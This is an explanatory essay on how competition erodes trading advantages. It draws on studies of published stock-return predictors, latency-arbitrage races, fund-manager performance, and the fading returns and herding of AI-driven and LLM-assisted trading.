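Finance journals have reported many characteristics that seem to predict which shares will outperform, such as a low price relative to a company's accounting value or a strong return over the past year. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 of these predictors from 80 studies, using data up to 2013. For each one, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of US shares that should do best and selling short the fifth that should do worst.

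| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Fall from the original return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 323 months | 0.58% | – |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.26% | 58% |

(The falls compare each predictor with itself, so they differ slightly from the falls in the simple averages.)

The period between the end of a paper's sample and its publication helps to separate the effect of luck from the effect of trading. If researchers test hundreds of characteristics and publish the ones that happened to work, returns should fall as soon as the sample ends, before most investors have read the paper. If investors then trade on the finding, returns should fall again after publication. If the return is a reward for bearing risk, publication should make no difference, because investors who know about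 the risk still want the reward.

McLean and Pontiff therefore attribute at most 26 percentage points of the fall to luck and at least 32 points (58 minus 26) to trading by investors who learned from the research. Some investors read drafts before publication, so their trading may also explain part of the earlier fall.

Returns were more than 0.2 percentage points a month below their original level during the first two years after publication, 0.41 points below it in the third year, and 0.43 in the fourth. From the sixth year on, they were 0.34 points below it. The estimates for single years are rough, but they suggest that investors took about three years to make full use of a published finding. Some of the return survived, as we would expect from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument about costly information.

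Other changes suggest that trading reduced the returns. After publication, trading volume in the affected shares rose by about 19 per cent. Short sellers had already bet slightly more against shares with low predicted returns than against those with high predicted returns, and this gap roughly tripled. Returns stayed higher for shares that were volatile or hard to trade, where mispricing is more expensive to correct.

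McLean and Pontiff also found a sign of crowding: after publication, a predictor's returns began to move with those of other published predictors. Before publication, its return rose by about 0.75 points for each 1-point rise in the average return on other unpublished predictors, and was unrelated to returns on published ones. After publication, the link to unpublished predictors almost vanished, and its return rose by about 0.64 points for each 1-point rise in the return on other published predictors. This would happen if the same investors were using many published methods and moving money in and out of them together.

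### How much was luck?

In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023), Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen studied 153 predictors across 93 countries and found that most still worked on new data. They argued that some decline is normal even for a genuine predictor, because a high measured return probably includes some good luck. A reader should therefore expect a lower return in future, just as an investor with a private signal of 120 estimates a value of 110.

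If a reader initially expects predictors to earn nothing on average, and the variance of true returns is three times that of the measurement errors, she should expect only three-quarters of any published return to continue. A return of 0.58 per cent would fall to about 0.44 per cent even if nobody traded on it. That is close to the first fall McLean and Pontiff measured, but this calculation doesn't explain why returns would fall again after publication.

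Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann estimated in 2020 that luck inflated the returns of 156 published predictors by only about 12 per cent, so trading could account for more of the decline after publication. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) cites their work as confirming that decline in a larger dataset. Researchers disagree mainly about how much of a published return was real to begin with, and agree more widely that returns fell afterwards.

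According to *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, the year of publication alone explains 30 per cent of the variation in how much predictors' risk-adjusted returns fell. The fall was 5 percentage points larger for each later year. This may be because more recent findings attracted more money, or because researchers had to search harder for them and so found more flukes.

The newest estimates are lower still. In *What Useful Alphas?*, the median predictor earned 0.48 per cent a month up to 2005 and 0.19 per cent afterwards. Among large companies after 2005, it earned only 0.07 per cent, which trading costs could easily use up. The paper splits the data by calendar date instead of each predictor's publication date, so its figures don't separate the effects of luck, publication and cheaper trading.

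### A race for a prize that stays

Some trading profits persist even though every competitor knows about them. The prices of an S&P 500 futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the index should move together. When the futures price jumps, a fast trader can buy the fund from someone whose offer still reflects the old price. This is a form of latency arbitrage, which *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) describes as using public information to trade against quotes that slower traders have not yet updated.

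In a 2015 paper, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim measured the price gaps between these two markets. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit per gap stayed at about 0.08 index points for each unit traded. Faster traders closed each gap sooner, but the next jump in the futures price opened another of about the same size.

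Suppose two equally fast firms evenly split price gaps worth $100,000 a day, and faster equipment costs each firm $20,000 a day. If only one upgrades, it captures every gap and keeps $80,000, while its rival gets nothing. If both upgrade, they split the gaps again and keep $30,000 each. Upgrading is more profitable whatever the other firm does, so both upgrade, and each ends up $20,000 a day worse off than if neither had. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma and notes that investors bear the cost through wider spreads between buying and selling prices.

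The prize is still $100,000 a day after both firms upgrade. A firm's lead lasts only until a rival becomes faster, but the total prize depends mainly on how often and how far prices jump. Trading on a published predictor, by contrast, reduces the mispricing, so there is less for anyone to win.

Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) studied these races using messages sent to the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary trading records show only the winner, but the messages included failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they also revealed the losers. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) summarises the results for shares in the FTSE 100 index:

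- Each share had about one race a minute.
- A typical race lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second).
- Races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for most of the wins and losses.
- Races accounted for about a third of the cost of liquidity, meaning what investors lose to spreads and to the effect of their own orders on prices. A market design that removed the races would reduce that cost by about a sixth.

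Aquilina and his colleagues estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in the world's share markets. Their times measure how closely rivals' messages followed one another at a single exchange, so they can't be compared with the 7 milliseconds above, which is how long a price gap between two cities lasted.

### Skilled managers and the money that follows them

Most fund managers who try to beat the market fail. In S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (2026), 67 per cent of active funds that buy large US companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, an improvement on 79 per cent in 2025. Morningstar (2026) compares active funds with the average passive fund of the same type, and counts those that closed as failures. On that measure, 36 per cent of active US share funds succeeded in the year to June 2026. (Funds Society (2026) gives 38 per cent for what appears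 to be the same study.)

Active funds beat their passive rivals less often over longer periods. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026* (2026) reports that over ten years, 25.5 per cent of funds investing in large, cheaply priced companies did so, but only 5 per cent of those investing in large growth companies.

Fees are only part of the reason. In 2025, 67 per cent of institutional accounts invested in large US companies trailed the S&P 500 even before fees, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*. Most accounts can trail the index even if professionals as a group match the market. When a few huge companies produce most of the index's gain, the many managers who hold a smaller share in them than the index does fall behind.

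Successful managers also tend not to repeat their success. In S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024*, fewer funds stayed in the top half for five years than chance would produce, which S&P takes as evidence that outperformance is usually luck. But Jonathan Berk and Richard Green showed in 2004 that past winners could stop outperforming even if some managers were skilled.

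In Berk and Green's model, investors move their money to managers who have done well. A manager's best ideas work only on a limited scale, because larger orders move prices against her and she has to add weaker ideas. Suppose her return above the benchmark is 5 per cent on a tiny fund and falls by 1 percentage point for every $100 million she manages. She charges a 1 per cent fee.

| Fund size | Return above benchmark before the fee | Return above benchmark after the fee |
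|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 4% | 3% |
| $200 million | 3% | 2% |
| $400 million | 1% | 0% |
| $500 million | 0% | −1% |

Investors keep adding money while they expect to beat the benchmark, so the fund grows to $400 million. At that size, they earn no more than they would in an index fund, while the manager collects $4 million a year. A less skilled manager who starts at 3 per cent instead of 5 attracts only $200 million and collects $2 million, and her investors also match the benchmark. The more skilled manager runs a larger fund and earns more, but past returns no longer help investors choose between the two.

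A manager can lose her advantage this way even if no rival copies her method, because her own clients' money uses it up. The argument explains why outperformance fades, but it explains less well why most funds underperform. Investors in the model expect to match the benchmark after fees, so the model cannot easily account for a ten-year success rate of 5 per cent. The rate may be that low because many investors move their money too slowly or overestimate their managers.

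### Has AI made advantages shorter-lived?

Chen, Sialm and Xu examined the returns of US hedge funds from 2005 to 2024 in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2026). They counted a fund as AI-driven only if its strategy description mentioned specific AI techniques for prediction and trading. According to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), AI-driven funds beat other hedge funds by about 0.5 percentage points a month before 2017, but the difference in later years was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

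The advantage shrank by about 0.06 points a year, a rate that would eliminate a half-point advantage in about eight years. Early adopters lost their advantage too. AI-driven funds beat funds without AI at the same firm by about 0.35 points a month, so the results probably don't just reflect better firms adopting AI. However, the sample of AI funds was small, at 2.7 per cent of the hedge funds in 2023.

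Funds that adopt newer tools may still gain an advantage as older ones fade. *Generative AI and Asset Management* found that hedge funds using generative AI earned 2 to 4 per cent a year more than those that did not, while other types of fund gained nothing.

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked GPT-4 whether headlines about 4,123 US companies were good or bad for their share prices. The headlines appeared after the model's training data ended, so that data could not have included the price movements that followed. Buying after good overnight news and selling short after bad news earned an average of 0.34 per cent a day before trading costs. But the strategy's Sharpe ratio, its return relative to its volatility, fell throughout the sample.

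| Period | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang call this "suggestive evidence" that wider use of LLMs was removing the opportunity. But the largest drop came between 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022 or GPT-4 until March 2023, so neither can explain it. The starting figure may also have been unusually high by chance, because a Sharpe ratio calculated from only three months of returns has a standard error of about 2.

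Longer records of news trading also show a decline, but a large advantage remains. In *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) removed the part of each news story that a company's existing characteristics could predict. The remainder still predicted returns up to 18 months ahead. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) reports that the resulting trading strategy's Sharpe ratio, measured over five-year periods, fell from a peak near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after 2018. Didisheim and colleagues attribute the fall to asset managers using language models, but the decline alone does not show who was using them.

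### Do AI users trade alike?

AI-driven hedge funds do not seem to have all followed the same signals. According to NBER's summary, the average correlation between the returns of pairs of these funds was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds using the same broad type of strategy. If competition eroded the AI funds' profits, many of the competitors may have been funds outside this group.

That result is uncertain because it reversed between drafts. An August 2025 version of the paper by Chen and colleagues reported that AI funds moved together more than other funds did. Both versions report that the outperformance faded.

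In *Implications of AI Usage for Financial Stability*, Leung, Wong and Lu (2025) of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority measured changes in funds' holdings instead of returns. They searched the prospectuses of 87,090 share funds for keywords related to AI. An LLM then read the 16,529 prospectuses that contained a keyword and judged whether each fund used AI to choose investments. The researchers compared 2,698 funds that used AI with similar funds that did not, from January 2022 to June 2024. When other AI-using funds increased their total holding of an asset by 10 per cent, an AI-using fund increased its own by about 1.8 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for funds without AI.

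How similarly the funds traded depended on what they used AI for. Funds that used it to predict asset values tended to trade in the same direction as each other, as did funds that used it to measure market sentiment, but each group had a slight tendency to trade in the opposite direction from AI users outside it. In volatile months, the funds predicting values increased their risky assets by about 2 per cent, while the funds measuring sentiment cut theirs by about 11 per cent.

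Leung and colleagues warn that prospectuses may be inaccurate and that people may still make some of the decisions. Funds run by the same company may also share a prospectus and a portfolio, which would make AI users look alike even if AI had no effect. The study does not measure whether trading alike reduced the funds' profits.

Large institutions' holdings across the US market became slightly more similar after 2016. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) used their quarterly filings to score how alike their portfolios were, with 1 meaning identical. The average score rose about 12 per cent, from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2016–2022, compared with a 42 per cent increase in Meng and Chen's simulated portfolios. The paper compares only earlier and later years and does not identify which institutions used AI, so other changes after 2016 could explain the increase.

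Outages make it easier to isolate the effect of AI, because investors suddenly lose access for reasons unrelated to the market. Researchers at Singapore Management University identified eight major ChatGPT outages, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, during US trading hours between February and August 2023. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also used outages and found signs that prices absorbed information more slowly while ChatGPT was down. If so, ChatGPT users normally help to shorten the time others have to profit from news.

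ChatGPT may also lead small investors to make the same mistakes as one another. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) studies this using unexpected outages and argues that the technology turns individual errors, which would otherwise cancel out, into a shared risk. The two findings are compatible, because investors who rely on one model may react faster to news and also misread it in the same way.

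CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, suggests that models trading on the same false pattern could move prices enough to make the pattern look real for a while, but it does not measure how often this happens. Most of the measured evidence ends in 2024 or earlier, so it covers much weaker models than investors use now.

### Predicting companies or predicting traders

All these records show competition eroding trading advantages, but their main limit is that they seldom show which advantages came from predicting other traders. A predictor based on company accounts may work because investors misjudge future profits. The winner of a speed race reacts to a price that has already changed, without having to work out what others believe. A fund's return combines the results of everything its manager did, whether or not it involved predicting other traders.

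Even the link between falling returns and competition is uncertain. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) points out that a similar decline can come from chance or from changes in the reward for risk, volatility, trading costs or the shares in the sample. McLean and Pontiff's evidence is stronger than most because they compared returns before and after a known date and also observed more short selling.

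The study came closest to separating the sources of an advantage when it grouped predictors by the data they used. Predictors based only on market data, such as past prices and trading volume, are the most likely to reflect the behaviour of other traders. Their returns were the highest before publication and fell the most afterwards, but the fall was not significantly larger than for the other groups. Past prices are also ambiguous, because a share can keep rising either when investors chase the trend or when they are slow to absorb good news.

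The sentiment funds in Leung and colleagues' study, about 15 per cent of the AI-using funds, are closer to Keynes's professionals because they use AI to judge other investors' mood and often to follow momentum. Leung and colleagues found that these funds traded alike and sold risky assets when markets were volatile. They did not report whether the funds profited from reading the market's mood, or whether the funds earned less as more of them tried it.
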